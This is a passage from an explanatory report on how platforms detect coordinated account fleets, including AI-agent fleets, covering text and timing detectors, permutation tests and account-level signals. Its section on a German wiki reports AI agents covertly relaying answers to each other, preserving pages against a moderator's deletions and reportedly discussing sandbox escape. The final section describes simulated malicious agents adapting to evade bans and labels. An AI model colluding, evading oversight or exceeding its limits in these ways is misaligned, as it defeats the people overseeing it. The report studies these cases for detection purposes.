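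The wording detector made different mistakes. During the war, it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) but only 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. Eight channels is a small sample, but the contrast suggests that a platform can't fix the problem by adjusting the cut-off once for each group, because the group at risk of being wrongly flagged depends on the detector and on what is in the news.

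An earlier study by the same researchers, *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026), shows another way language can distort such scores. It combined similarity of meaning with three other signals: variety of vocabulary, bursts of activity and phrases shared with other sources. The pro-Russian military channel Rybar scored highest for similarity of meaning but last overall, mainly because it writes in Russian and so shared almost no phrases with the English-language channels. The study concludes that no single signal is enough. Rybar's low rank is not good evidence that it acts independently, since writing in a different language would also have lowered a coordinated channel's score.

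Platforms can combine text with information that outsiders lack. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* describes a Google system that examines how accounts are related and uses language models to recognise new kinds of synthetic spam. The paper reports a false positive rate below 0.05% on a set of 16,250 candidate channels. This is far lower than 16.6%, but the two numbers come from different tasks. Spam networks that produce large amounts of video or text probably resemble the loud planted campaigns, for which the meaning detector also made few mistakes.

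### The same detectors inside a simulation

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated version of the Telegram channels, the "twin" in the paper's title. The language model Qwen2.5-72B ran 100 channels. For each one, it received the real channel's description, eight of its posts and a feed of recent messages. Another 20 channels, belonging to governments and state media, replayed their real posts.

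No detector worked well there. For a paraphrased campaign with four posts a day, the meaning detector's AUC was 0.61 and 0.58 in two runs, compared with 1.00 among real channels. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it had to flag more than half of the 120 others.

The simulated channels were too much alike. Without a campaign, their median score was 6.1, about 40 times the 0.14 of their real counterparts. A score of 6.1 means the five strongest ties averaged more than 1, which is possible only if some posts each matched several posts on another channel. All the agents used the same model and reacted to the same official news. They also wrote about the conflict too often, in 40% of their posts on a test day in May, compared with 19% for the real channels.

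*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) supports part of this explanation. Its simulated agents wrote short posts and voted on each other's, and the votes decided what appeared in the feed. The feed made the agents' final posts more similar in wording on every topic tested. The paper measured similarity in words rather than embeddings, but its results suggest that agents can grow more alike just by reading the same popular posts.

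The campaign was also harder to see because its channels published an average of 45.5 ordinary posts a day in the simulation, instead of ten. By the same arithmetic, each tie would be 4/49.5 and the score 0.40, about the same as the slow campaigns' score. So this campaign might have been hard to find even among real channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis mention both causes but consider the similar background much more important.

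#### Channels that repeated the campaign's message

In some runs, each campaign channel appeared in the feeds of five organic agents. These agents rarely forwarded its posts, but some began to make the same claims in their own words. In the two runs with a paraphrased campaign, 15 organic channels published 46 such posts in one run and 31 in the other. When no organic agent followed the campaign, none repeated its claims.

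Antonakaki and Ioannidis warn that detectors can mistake channels persuaded by a campaign for part of it. In each of these two runs, the meaning detector flagged 11 of the 15 channels that had repeated the claims, or 73%. It also flagged about half of the other organic channels, so the difference depends on only a few cases. The channels that repeated the claims also tended to share the political perspective of the channel whose voice the campaign had imitated, which may have made them look similar from the start.

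The problem is still likely to arise on real platforms. If Marta, the invented nurse, persuades real bakers to recommend the blender, their posts will resemble hers because the campaign worked. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest looking at account histories, changes in the network over time and who influenced whom.

### From channels to personal accounts

The planted campaigns differ from a fleet of personas. Their Telegram channels broadcast to subscribers, and the test included no graph of likes or follows, so it doesn't measure how much such a graph would add to detection. A channel that covers a war may publish dozens of posts a day, while Marta might mention the blender once a week. The detector would match her post with a teammate's only if both appeared within six hours.

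That time limit also equals the longest delay in the planted campaigns, so the test doesn't show how well the detector would find a campaign that spreads one message over several days. A longer limit would catch more of such a campaign's posts but also match more unrelated ones.

Fleets could also be harder to distinguish from ordinary accounts on a platform with millions of accounts. The detector adds up each channel's five strongest ties, and ordinary accounts would have closer matches, and so higher scores, when there are more accounts to compare. The scores of a fleet whose members already match each other would rise less. The test included only channels in English and Russian, and a single language model wrote all the campaigns.

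The planted channels had only two weeks of history, whereas real operators often use older accounts. This probably mattered little for these five detectors, which ignore account age. However, an operator who spent months building varied histories would presumably produce less repetitive ordinary posts.

Some real operations may also be easier to find than the slow campaigns in the test. A detector that looks for similar meaning would probably have easily found the accounts that DFRLab studied, which posted an average of 84 comments a day in channels for the occupied territories and didn't take part in discussions.

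### Detectors of AI-written text

Instead of comparing accounts, a detector can check whether a language model wrote a post. In research cited by He and colleagues, people identified AI-written text with 50% to 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

Many automatic detectors measure how predictable each word is, because language models tend to choose words that another model would also rate as likely. Others train on examples of human-written and AI-written text. Both approaches have trouble with short posts, which contain so few words.

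In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on replies to real discussions on Reddit and Telegram. They gave language models a description of a real user, sometimes with the user's earlier messages, and asked for a reply about as long as the user's own.

| Test | Existing detectors | New detectors |
|---|---|---|
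| Single messages from the same dataset | 0.60–0.70 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Single messages from fox8 data | 0.54–0.62 | 0.71–0.72 |
| Whole accounts from fox8 data | 0.67–0.86 | 0.94–0.99 |

The numbers are AUCs. The new detectors are three language models that Trokhymovych and colleagues trained on their own data. The new detectors lost most of their advantage on messages from the fox8 botnet, a group of Twitter accounts exposed by the ChatGPT refusals they posted.

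Existing detectors generally did better on longer messages. Their AUCs were 0.58 to 0.63 on messages of up to 50 characters, and four of the five reached 0.72 to 0.79 on messages of more than 150 characters. Larger language models and access to a user's earlier messages both made the text harder to detect.

Averaging the scores of an account's messages helped much more. With 20 messages per account, one of the new detectors reached an AUC of about 0.97, up from 0.72 for a single message. If its errors on different messages had been independent and its scores had followed a bell curve, 20 messages would have given about 0.995. The real gain was smaller, probably because some people consistently write in a way that looks like AI, and averaging more of their messages doesn't correct that error.

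The fox8 accounts were also easy to detect. They used older models, and researchers had found them because they gave themselves away. Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that their detectors may do much worse on more advanced bots. Averaging also relies on an account posting AI-written text often, so it would help less with a persona that mainly likes and reposts.

Results on factual posts are much worse. For *CrisisFake*, Zhou and Zhan (2026) collected 3,000 human posts about disasters and had a language model write new posts from the same facts. They tested 14 combinations of detection method and language model and got AUCs between 0.40 and 0.52. At a cut-off meant to flag 5% of human posts, the best combination caught 3.6% of the AI-written ones, less than the 5% expected from flagging posts at random.

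The test included AI-proofread versions of the human posts to make the task harder. In 7% of cases, the AI-written post was identical to the proofread human one. A short report such as "82 killed in Philippines by 7.2-magnitude earthquake" leaves little room for a personal style, so its text may contain no evidence of who wrote it.

A detector retrained on disaster posts reached an AUC of 0.82, but it had apparently learned much more about surface differences in the dataset than about authorship. A simple classifier that used only seven surface features, such as hashtags, links and length, reached 0.78 when it compared original human posts with factual AI-written ones. After Zhou and Zhan evened out differences in these features, the retrained detector's AUC on the same comparison fell from 0.73 to 0.59. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about other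 datasets, even though its own detector scored an F1 of 0.97 on one of them.

A classifier could distinguish the simulated Telegram channels' posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96, which seems more encouraging, but it had trained on labelled posts from the same simulation. An investigator who finds an unknown fleet has no labelled posts from it and may not know which model the operator uses.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not identify a fleet. A disaster victim may use a language model to translate a call for help, and a real nurse may use one to correct her English. The detector would correctly flag their posts as partly AI-written, but that would not be evidence that anyone else controlled their accounts.

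## Deciding whether a suspicious group is really coordinated

A detector that ranks accounts will always put some at the top, even on a platform with no fleet. Before treating those accounts as a fleet, an investigator has to ask how often independent accounts would score as high by chance, and whether the accounts might have an innocent reason to act alike. A permutation test can estimate how often such scores occur by chance, but it is easy to get wrong.

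### A permutation test, step by step

In a permutation test, the investigator compares the real data with copies that contain the same actions but shuffled account names. Suppose accounts A, B and C have each edited a shared website twice.

| Page | Earlier edit | Later edit | Different accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, 10:00 | B, 10:20 | Yes |
| 2 | B, 11:00 | A, 11:30 | Yes |
| 3 | C, 14:00 | C, 14:10 | No |

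The test has four steps:

1. Without looking at the names, the investigator lists every pair of edits to the same page within an hour of each other. Here there are three.
2. The investigator counts the cross-account pairs, in which different accounts made the two edits. Here there are two.
3. The investigator shuffles the names among the six edits and counts again. The pages and times stay the same, and each account still has two edits.
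4. After many shuffles, the investigator checks how often the count was at least as high as the real one, and how often it was at least as low.

There are 90 ways to arrange the names. Of these, 48 give three cross-account pairs, 36 give two and six give none. The real count of two is neither unusually high nor unusually low, since 93% of the arrangements give two or more and 47% give two or fewer.

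An unusually high count would mean that different accounts tended to edit the same pages close together, perhaps because they were cooperating. An unusually low count would mean that accounts tended to follow their own edits with further edits, as people do when they correct typing mistakes. An investigator who checks only for high counts could see a low one and wrongly conclude that there was no pattern.

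Real data allow far too many arrangements to try them all, so investigators use a random sample. If b of B shuffles give a count at least as extreme as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) ÷ (1 + B).

*A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) adds one to the numerator and denominator when calculating a p-value, so the result can't be zero. With 2,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2,001, or about 0.0005. Checking both directions doubles it to about 0.001.

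### Cooperation on a German wiki

Researchers could try such a test on the agents that traded answers on a German wiki in 2026, a rare case where the cooperation is already plain. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, published its findings on 4 September. According to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, a summary on a company blog, agents that described themselves as OpenAI models posted about 18,000 messages under more than 3,700 names between 11 May and 22 June. Most of the messages were on DseWiki, a programming wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates about 13,000 of the edits to the week from 16 June.

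The agents had to answer a series of questions about US statistics, with only seconds for each. Their instructions didn't mention other agents. Each agent stopped running within an hour and shared no memory with the rest, but it could pass on what it had learned through the wiki. In one message, an agent listed the US states that had come up so far and asked any agent further along to add the next ones. In another, an agent warned that a session would end after the final answer, so agents should post that answer on the wiki before submitting it. When a volunteer moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, an agent created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ".

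Several kinds of evidence linked the messages to OpenAI. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) reports that the agents worked at superhuman speed and that about half had names suggesting a connection with the company. According to noze, 98.5% of the edits on DseWiki came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Azure has many other customers, so this alone would not have identified the source, but visits from OpenAI addresses followed. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company later confirmed the incident and called it misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions.

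The Nightingale researchers saw only what the agents wrote in public, and they don't know whether the task was part of training or testing. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes the task as probably a test of hacking ability, although the questions in the messages were about statistics.

These agents openly called each other agents, and their names included "OpenAIResearcher". A covert fleet posing as ordinary people would avoid both, so the incident is little help in learning to recognise one from its posts. It is more useful for testing statistical measures of coordination, because the text shows that the agents cooperated. The Moltbook studies cannot be used for this because their labels are weak.

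### A faulty test and its correction

Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, analysed the Nightingale data, 14,591 revisions (saved edits) under 3,103 names. The first analysis produced a p-value of 0.0005, which seemed strong evidence that different agents were coordinating.

This result came from an error in the first step. Before shuffling the names, Murtuza had removed every pair in which the same agent made both edits. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs were cross-agent, so the real count was already the highest possible. Shuffling then gave some pairs the same name twice, which could only lower the count. Any large dataset would have produced the same result, whether or not its agents cooperated.

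The error does little harm in the small example. Dropping page 3 leaves two pairs, both cross-account, and 60 of the 90 arrangements match that count. With more than two million pairs, a shuffle has practically no chance of matching the observed count. Murtuza noticed the mistake because the number of cross-agent pairs exactly equaled the total number of pairs.

For the corrected test, Murtuza listed the pairs without looking at the names and checked both directions. The main version included only agents with at least five edits and left out eight busy pages, such as the wiki's front page. Almost every agent edits such pages, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of edits. Including the eight pages would have raised the total from 27,162 pairs to 556,513.

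Different agents made the two edits in 24,052 of the 27,162 pairs (88.6%). This was significantly fewer than in the shuffled data, so agents followed up their own edits more often than chance would predict. The difference was in the same direction for every minimum number of edits that Murtuza tried.

Yet Murtuza also found relay messages in 4,320 of 13,692 revisions (31.6%) by searching for the agents' own vocabulary, including "relay", "cohort" and the numbers of the question rounds. An earlier search for general words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33.

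The exact share is uncertain. Murtuza sampled 132 flagged revisions and found at least one of the more distinctive terms in each, but this doesn't show that each was addressed to another agent. Even if many were not, the quoted messages clearly show that agents passed answers to one another.

#### Why the timing test missed it

The corrected test had almost no room to find cooperation. It covered 606 agents and 6,467 revisions, or about 10.7 revisions each. If all the agents had been equally active, the chance that a shuffle would give both edits in a pair the same name would be

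(10.7 − 1) ÷ (6,467 − 1) ≈ 0.15%.

The shuffled data would therefore contain about 41 same-agent pairs and 27,121 cross-agent pairs. Even perfect cooperation could add only 41 more cross-agent pairs. The real data contained 3,110 same-agent pairs. The test could have pointed to cooperation only if individual agents had almost never edited the same page twice in a day. Murtuza acknowledges that the test had limited power with so many agents.

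A high number of same-agent pairs was also likely because the agents ran only briefly. If each name belonged to an agent that ran for less than an hour, all of that agent's edits to a page would fall within the test's 24-hour window. The shuffle spread each name across six weeks, so the comparison mainly showed that each agent worked in a single session.

A timing test across a whole dataset can therefore miss cooperation that is obvious from the text. This is a serious problem when detecting covert fleets, because their operators can keep the agents' planning in private files, leaving outsiders with little more than the times and targets of public actions. A timing test that finds no sign of coordination, or even suggests the opposite, is weak evidence that the accounts are independent.

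Testing how agents respond to particular events may be more informative. In the data, 62 revisions reversed specific deletions. One moderator made all the deletions, and 53 different agents restored the pages. This shows widespread persistence but not necessarily cooperation, because each agent may have wanted the page for its own task.

### What counts as chance

When an investigator shuffles names or times for a baseline, the choice of what to shuffle determines which similarities need an explanation. Shuffling everything makes ordinary habits look suspicious, while keeping too much of the original pattern can hide a real fleet.

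Silva and colleagues built a null model that adjusts for how active each account is and how popular each item is. In data from a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74, so a fixed cut-off would have treated them alike. Under the null model, the less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, but the more active pair's was above 0.9, because two such busy accounts would usually be even more similar by chance.

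A small p-value is weak evidence when a platform tests many pairs. In a sample of about 800,000 pairs that shared at least one hashtag, fewer than 1% had a p-value below 0.01. If the pairs were independent, chance alone would put about 1% of them, or 8,000 pairs, below that level, so a platform could not treat every pair below 0.01 as a discovery.

Combining p-values across hashtags, links and retweets, and across all of an account's partners, gave a mean AUC of about 0.75 on nine known operations. It ranged from 1.00 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where organic accounts usually looked more suspicious than the operation's. Only about half of the operations' accounts could be tested, because the rest had too little activity of the required kinds.

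#### Four definitions of chance

Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, examined how the choice of null model affects timing tests. They used 26 known operations, together with organic accounts that had used the same hashtags on the same dates. For each pair of accounts that acted on the same item, they measured how quickly one followed the other and compared this with randomised times. They turned the p-value into a score:

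score = −ln(p) − 1

The score averages zero for independent accounts and rises as a group's timing becomes harder to explain by chance. The table shows typical scores for all kinds of action combined.

| What the null model keeps | Organic pairs | Operation pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The overall period of activity | 0.215 | 5.78 |
| Each account's period of activity | 0.114 | 4.04 |
| Each account's daily rhythm | 0.012 | 1.13 |
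| How quickly each item spread | 0.006 | 1.10 |

When a null model keeps more ordinary behaviour, the scores of organic pairs correctly move closer to zero. But the operation's score also falls, because some of its coordination now counts as chance. For example, if only two accounts shared a link and the model keeps the link's sharing times, there are no other accounts' shares to compare theirs with.

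The two simplest models recovered the operations best. Iannucci and colleagues suspect this is partly due to the data, which include at most 100 posts per organic account from the dates of each operation. An operation's accounts were active for much longer, so two of their posts looked more surprising when they appeared close together. The dataset may also lack operations that imitated ordinary timing well, because it includes only those the platform caught.

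#### Dense groups almost everywhere

Iannucci and colleagues then searched 199 networks for the group with the strongest links, removing accounts one at a time, much as FRAUDAR does. Each network covered one kind of action, or all kinds combined, in a single operation. They shuffled the link strengths 100 times and checked whether the real group was denser than the groups in the shuffled networks.

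| What the null model keeps | Networks with a significantly dense group | Networks where the group matched the operation better than a random selection |
|---|---|---|
| The overall period of activity | 181 | 127 |
| Each account's period of activity | 192 | 143 |
| Each account's daily rhythm | 190 | 112 |
| How quickly each item spread | 184 | 84 |

Under the null model that preserves how quickly items spread, 184 of the 199 networks contained a group too dense to be a coincidence, but often that group was not the operation. It identified the operation's accounts better than a random selection did in only 84 networks. An investigator can therefore accuse the wrong people even when a permutation test correctly rejects chance.

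### Why rare fleets produce mostly false alarms

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags if fleets are rare. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, 500 of which belong to a fleet, and a detector flags 80% of the fleet. The table uses the false positive rates that Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured, 0.3% for loud planted campaigns and 16.6% for slow ones.

| False positive rate | Fleet accounts flagged | Organic accounts flagged | Precision |
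|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 400 | 2,999 | 12% |
| 16.6% | 400 | 165,917 | 0.24% |

A platform that suspended every flagged account would suspend about seven organic accounts for each member of the fleet at the lower rate, and more than 400 at the higher rate. For at least half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than one in 2,500 organic accounts.

Requiring two detectors to agree helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose a platform has 500 fleet accounts and about a million organic ones. A text detector and a timing detector each catch 80% of the fleet and wrongly flag 0.3% of organic accounts, with independent errors. Both would flag 320 fleet accounts and about nine organic ones, a precision of 97%. But people who react to the same news may post similar text at similar times. If the timing detector also flagged half of the organic accounts that the text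 detector had flagged, about 1,500 would remain and precision would be only 18%.

An investigator can also narrow the search. If 10,000 accounts discuss blenders and all 500 members of the fleet are among them, a false positive rate of 0.3% gives a precision of 93%. The false positive rate would probably be higher among these accounts, though, because they share an interest. If it rose to 16.6%, precision would fall to 20%.

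#### How small a fleet can be

Narrowing the search also makes weaker coordination detectable. Iannucci and colleagues calculated how high the average score within a group of k accounts must be before a fast test can notice the group among n accounts. The required score is the smaller of

√n ÷ (k − 1) and √(2n(n − 1)) ÷ (k(k − 1)).

For 500 accounts among 1,000,000, this gives 2.0. If the average is below about 0.17, no test of these scores is reliable, even with unlimited computing power. Among 10,000 accounts, the fast test needs an average of only 0.057. The known operations averaged 1.13 under the null model that keeps daily rhythms, so the fast tests could detect a similar fleet among the people who discuss blenders but not across the whole platform.

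These limits assume that organic accounts are independent. The 9,500 organic accounts in the blender group form about 45 million pairs. If these pairs had an average score of 0.012, as organic pairs did under the same null model, they would add about 540,000 to the group's total, compared with about 141,000 from the fleet's pairs. A test based on the total would flag the group, but mostly because ordinary people had reacted to the same things.

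The calculation concerns whether a group exists. Identifying its members is at least as hard, so a platform might have good evidence that a fleet is active in a discussion but not enough to suspend any particular account.

### People with ordinary reasons to act alike

Organic accounts can be highly synchronised without coordinating, as those studied by Iannucci and colleagues show. When the researchers combined all kinds of action and used a method that was given the size of each operation, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts it selected belonged to the operation, depending on the null model. The selected accounts had average scores 1.5 to 3.8 times those of the operation. An investigator who assumed that the most synchronised group was the operation would usually have accused organic users.

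Claims about governments have failed for a similar reason. An earlier study reported "intentional, strategic interaction" among influence operations from 13 states. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) repeated the investigation, but compared the operations with organic accounts that had discussed the same topics at the same time. Retweets between accounts in Qatar's operations and those in operations run by Egypt and the United Arab Emirates looked suspicious at first, but the comparison gave a p-value of 0.49, and none of the links between states was significant. The accounts' behaviour gives no reason to think the governments cooperated, though it doesn't prove that they never did.

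Fans are likely to cause this kind of false alarm because they watch the same accounts and react to the same announcements. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* attributes much organic synchrony to shared identities and emotions that spread between people. If a blender company announces a sale at noon, 200 fans may share the news within five minutes. Compared with random users, they would look like a fleet, so the investigator should compare them with fans of another brand on the day of a similar sale.

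Activists often do coordinate, so even a perfect comparison may not show whether a group of them is deceptive. A campaign group may ask its members to post the same sentence at six o'clock, and a permutation test would correctly reject the hypothesis that they posted independently. But a person who copies a slogan because they agree with it isn't pretending to be someone else. The platform would need to know whether real people chose to join and whether anyone hid who was behind the campaign.

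A publisher may also run 20 local news accounts from one office, using the same software and agency stories. Those accounts could share a schedule, an internet address and much of their text. Common control is therefore not enough to justify a penalty either, if the accounts state openly who runs them.

#### Customers of the same AI assistant

People who use the same AI assistant may write alike without knowing each other. If 200 bakers ask it to improve their blender reviews, the reviews may end up with the same structure and many of the same phrases. A text detector might then group the bakers together, even though each of them owned a blender and gave their own opinion of it.

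Simulations suggest that independent agents could often be mistaken for a coordinated group when they share a language model and read the same news. In the simulated Telegram channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis built with a single model, the meaning detector wrongly flagged more than half of the organic channels. But the model wrote everything in those channels, whereas a real person may ask an assistant only to correct a few sentences. A shared model also doesn't make all text equally similar, and sharing a task seemed to matter more in the simulation by Orlando and colleagues.

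Agents built on the same model may even go to the same places without arranging it. Noze explains the wiki incident using the idea of a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for a choice that seems obvious to people who have to meet but can't communicate. Models with the same training might settle on the same obscure website for this reason. Willison suggests that agents may instead have learned about the wiki during training, and that later ones started with that knowledge. In either case, their arrival at the same website would not show that they had been in contact beforehand.

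Outside investigators can rarely see which assistant an account uses, so they can't easily compare suspected agents with unconnected accounts that use the same assistant. They should therefore be cautious about treating similar style as evidence that the accounts share an operator.

### Evidence that should come before a penalty

An investigator should test a suspected group on data that wasn't used to choose it. If 200 accounts stood out because they reposted the same ten posts about a blender in March, the investigator could keep the same list of accounts and check whether they also act alike in April on posts about other subjects. Fans of the blender would probably stop acting alike once the subject changed, while a fleet that serves several clients might continue. A fleet with only one goal could still be mistaken for fans.

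Investigators should also choose the comparison accounts, the time window and the similarity cut-off before they see the result. Otherwise they can keep changing them until the suspected accounts look suspicious. Comparing the suspected accounts with people who follow the same topic, post about as often and live in similar time zones would remove several ordinary explanations.

If the group still stands out, somebody should read its posts. Murtuza's timing test would have given the wrong impression of the wiki, but reading a few messages was enough to show what the agents were doing. Reading the posts can also clear a group, for example if its members name the organisation that asked them to post.

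The platform then needs evidence of control and deception. Repeated logins from the same devices would be stronger evidence of a single controller than similar wording, although people in one household or office may also share a connection. Evidence of deception might be an invented job, a profile picture shared by several supposedly different people, or a claim of independence by an account that follows an operator's instructions. Two hundred accounts with both kinds of evidence are much more likely to be a covert fleet than 200 that only posted at the same time.

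Investigators should also have evidence against each account that faces a penalty. Suppose they prove that one operator runs 150 accounts in a group of 200. The other 50 may belong to real people whom the fleet persuaded. Suspending all 200 because the group as a whole failed a test would punish those people for believing what the fleet posted.

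## Account costs, enforcement and the records of model providers

The best evidence that one operator controls 200 accounts is often in records that only the platform has. These records show how each account was opened and run, so most of them stay the same however well a language model varies the posts.

### Signals behind the accounts

Outside researchers can see what an account posts and often when it acts. The platform can also compare the details in this table.

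| Signal | What the platform can compare | Does it depend on how the account behaves? | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up details | Names, email addresses and creation times | No | A model can invent varied names and biographies, but a batch of accounts may still share a creation date |
| Phone number | Numbers that verified several accounts or came from one supplier | No | Very little, since each account still needs a number that receives texts |
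| Device | Identifiers and settings that the app or browser reports | No | Little, though a model can help write software that imitates many phones |
| Network address | The internet connection behind each action | No | Nothing, since agents have to connect from somewhere |
| Payment | Cards or wallets that paid for advertisements or badges | Only if it buys something | Nothing |
| App permissions | Outside applications that may act through the account | Only if it uses one | Agents that operate a browser may not need any |

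These signals should expose a fleet more easily than an exchange. Members of an exchange opened their accounts at different times, with their own phones and numbers, and may have only the service that uses their accounts in common. A former Facebook data scientist, writing for the Social Science Research Council, says such services, known as "autolikers", are common in Latin America and Asia. A member's account might be used from its owner's phone in Lima and from a server in Singapore on the same afternoon. Marta, the nurse, is invented, so her account's records lead to the operator or to somebody the operator paid.

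An investigator who traces an account may learn who set it up but not who is using it, because some accounts are sold ready-made. In its 2025 test, NATO StratCom COE bought such accounts for advertising on Meta, TikTok and YouTube. Accounts can also share records for innocent reasons. For example, mobile networks often put many customers behind one IP address, and phone companies reassign old numbers.

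### Collusion networks on Facebook

Farooqi and colleagues had a rare chance to test such signals on paid engagement. In *Measuring and Mitigating OAuth Access Token Abuse by Collusion Networks* (2017), they studied services that used members' access tokens to trade likes, then tested countermeasures with Facebook.

A member of such a network gave an application, such as Apple's iMovie, permission to use their Facebook account. Because the application had weak security settings, the member could pass its token to the network, which used it to like other members' posts. Facebook's record of app permissions therefore listed iMovie, which many honest people also used. Voelker reports in *Fake 'Likes' and Targeting Collusion Networks*, a commentary on the study, that more than half of the 100 most popular outside applications had this weakness.

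Farooqi and colleagues repeatedly requested likes for decoy accounts and so identified more than a million accounts that supplied the likes. CBS News' *Collusion Networks Generate 100 Million Fake 'Likes' On Facebook* reports that the networks produced at least 100 million likes and comments.

Facebook could not simply suspend everyone involved. As Voelker explains, the members were real users whom the company wanted to keep, and the applications had millions of legitimate users too. The countermeasures therefore targeted the traded likes:

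1. Facebook limited how many actions each token could perform.
2. It cancelled tokens that the decoys had exposed, and eventually cancelled all newly exposed tokens every day.
3. It ran SynchroTrap, the detector that groups accounts whose actions match in target and time.
4. It limited the likes that could come from one network address, then from one autonomous system, a large block of addresses that a single organisation runs.

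The networks adapted to every limit on tokens, and their size probably made this easy. A network with 500,000 tokens can deliver 100,000 likes a day by using each token once every five days, so even a strict limit per token hardly matters. It can also replace cancelled tokens when members come back for more likes. SynchroTrap had little effect because the networks used different accounts for each post and spread out each account's likes.

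The limits on IP addresses stopped nearly all the activity. Members had separate phones and habits, but the likes they traded came from the engagement networks' own servers. A network could rotate through many addresses to stay below the limit on each, but this didn't help if they all belonged to the same hosting company.

A fleet on one rented server would share an IP address, but it might never send enough traffic to reach the platform's limit for that address. If 200 personas each act five times a day, the server sends only 1,000 actions a day, far fewer than a service that sells likes by the thousand. The platform would have to look for accounts that repeatedly share an address, rather than addresses with heavy traffic. An operator can avoid sharing an address by routing each persona through a different household's connection, but this makes the fleet more expensive.

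It is unclear how long the success on Facebook lasted. Facebook told CBS News in 2017 that it no longer saw the activity. But CBS then enrolled a fake account in one of the networks, again through iMovie, and two of the account's posts gained dozens of likes within minutes.

Platforms can also miss abuse that outsiders can find. *A measurement-driven approach towards understanding and detecting abuse of third-party apps* (Farooqi, 2021) reports that attackers created hundreds of thousands of Twitter applications, which posted hundreds of millions of spam tweets, and that Twitter did not notice them for months. A model Farooqi trained without Twitter's help found the abuse much earlier and could have prevented tens of millions of those tweets.

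### Blocking now or removing later

If a platform acts immediately, its opponents can learn from the result. In *Following Their Footsteps*, DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues (2018) studied five services that inflated Instagram accounts using passwords supplied by their customers. Two services traded likes and follows among customers, while the other three used customers' accounts to like or follow strangers, hoping some would do the same in return. DeKoven and colleagues estimated the revenue of three of the services at more than $1 million a month.

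Services quickly changed their methods when Instagram blocked their actions, but were much less likely to react when Instagram let the actions through and removed them a day later. A service whose requests fail can try variations until one works, but it gets much slower feedback when a like disappears the next day.

Delaying removal is less attractive against an agent fleet than against fake likes. If Instagram removes a like after a day, the count is correct again, but if it removes Marta's post about the blender after a day, people have already read it. The platform could show the post to fewer people in the meantime, which would limit the damage without alerting the operator. If the detector had made a mistake, though, a real nurse would lose readers without knowing why.

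### The account bill for a fleet

Banning an account costs its operator little if a replacement is cheap. In the year to July 2025, the average price of phone verification was $0.10 for a British number, $0.26 for an American one and $4.93 for a Japanese one, according to the University of Cambridge's price index, the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index.

| Phone number | Price each | 200 accounts | 200 working accounts if one in ten works | 200 accounts for a year, with replacements |
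|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | $0.10 | $20 | $200 | $125 |
| American | $0.26 | $52 | $520 | $324 |
| Japanese | $4.93 | $986 | $9,860 | $6,153 |

The one-in-ten rate comes from IntelEye's co-founder, who said that was the share of its purchased accounts that worked. The one-year bill is based on a different assumption, that every account works at first but platforms remove 50.4% every five weeks, the average rate in the test by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues. The operator would need about 1,048 replacements. If only one in ten accounts worked and platforms also removed accounts at that rate, a year of American numbers would cost about $3,200.

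These sums cover only phone verification. The operator also has to pay for the model and the network connections, and can't quickly replace Marta's year of posts about baking. Still, the cost of phone numbers is unlikely to deter a company or government that wants to run a fleet.

Police have begun to act against the suppliers. In October 2025, Europol announced raids in Latvia on a service that rented out phone numbers registered in more than 80 countries. Police arrested seven people and seized 40,000 active SIM cards and about 1,200 SIM boxes, which each hold many cards. Europol estimated that customers had used the service to create more than 49 million accounts. That is over 1,200 accounts per active card seized, so the service must have reused its numbers across platforms, gone through many more cards, or both.

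If such raids make numbers scarce, engagement sellers will probably suffer more than fleet operators. At $5 per number, replacing the 30,011 accounts that delivered engagement in the NATO centre's test would cost about $150,000, compared with $1,000 for a fleet of 200 accounts.

### Warnings and bans in simulations

Two simulations tested how AI agents respond when a platform acts against them. Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, put 100 malicious agents among 900 ordinary ones and ran each experiment ten times. The malicious agents spread false news in one version and sold fraudulent products in another. They could recognise each other's posts and share what they had learned. On average, an agent acted once every 50 rounds.

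A simulation by Ren and colleagues suggests why an operator would pay for many accounts. They kept the number of initial posts constant and varied the number of malicious agents. A hundred rarely active agents attracted more likes and reposts than one very active agent, although the gain from each additional agent eventually shrank.

They then tried three countermeasures against the false news. Giving ordinary agents accurate information in advance had some effect. Bans worked better. GPT-4 checked the agents' behaviour every ten rounds, and the simulation removed those it flagged. Warning labels worked best, but this was an ideal case, because the simulation labelled every malicious post from the halfway point without error.

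The malicious agents responded to the labels by writing many more new posts and choosing their words more carefully. After seeing other agents banned, the survivors behaved more like ordinary users, and the detector caught a gradually smaller share of them. Some of this decline may have occurred because a detector tends to catch the most obvious agents first, leaving those that are harder to find even if they haven't changed.

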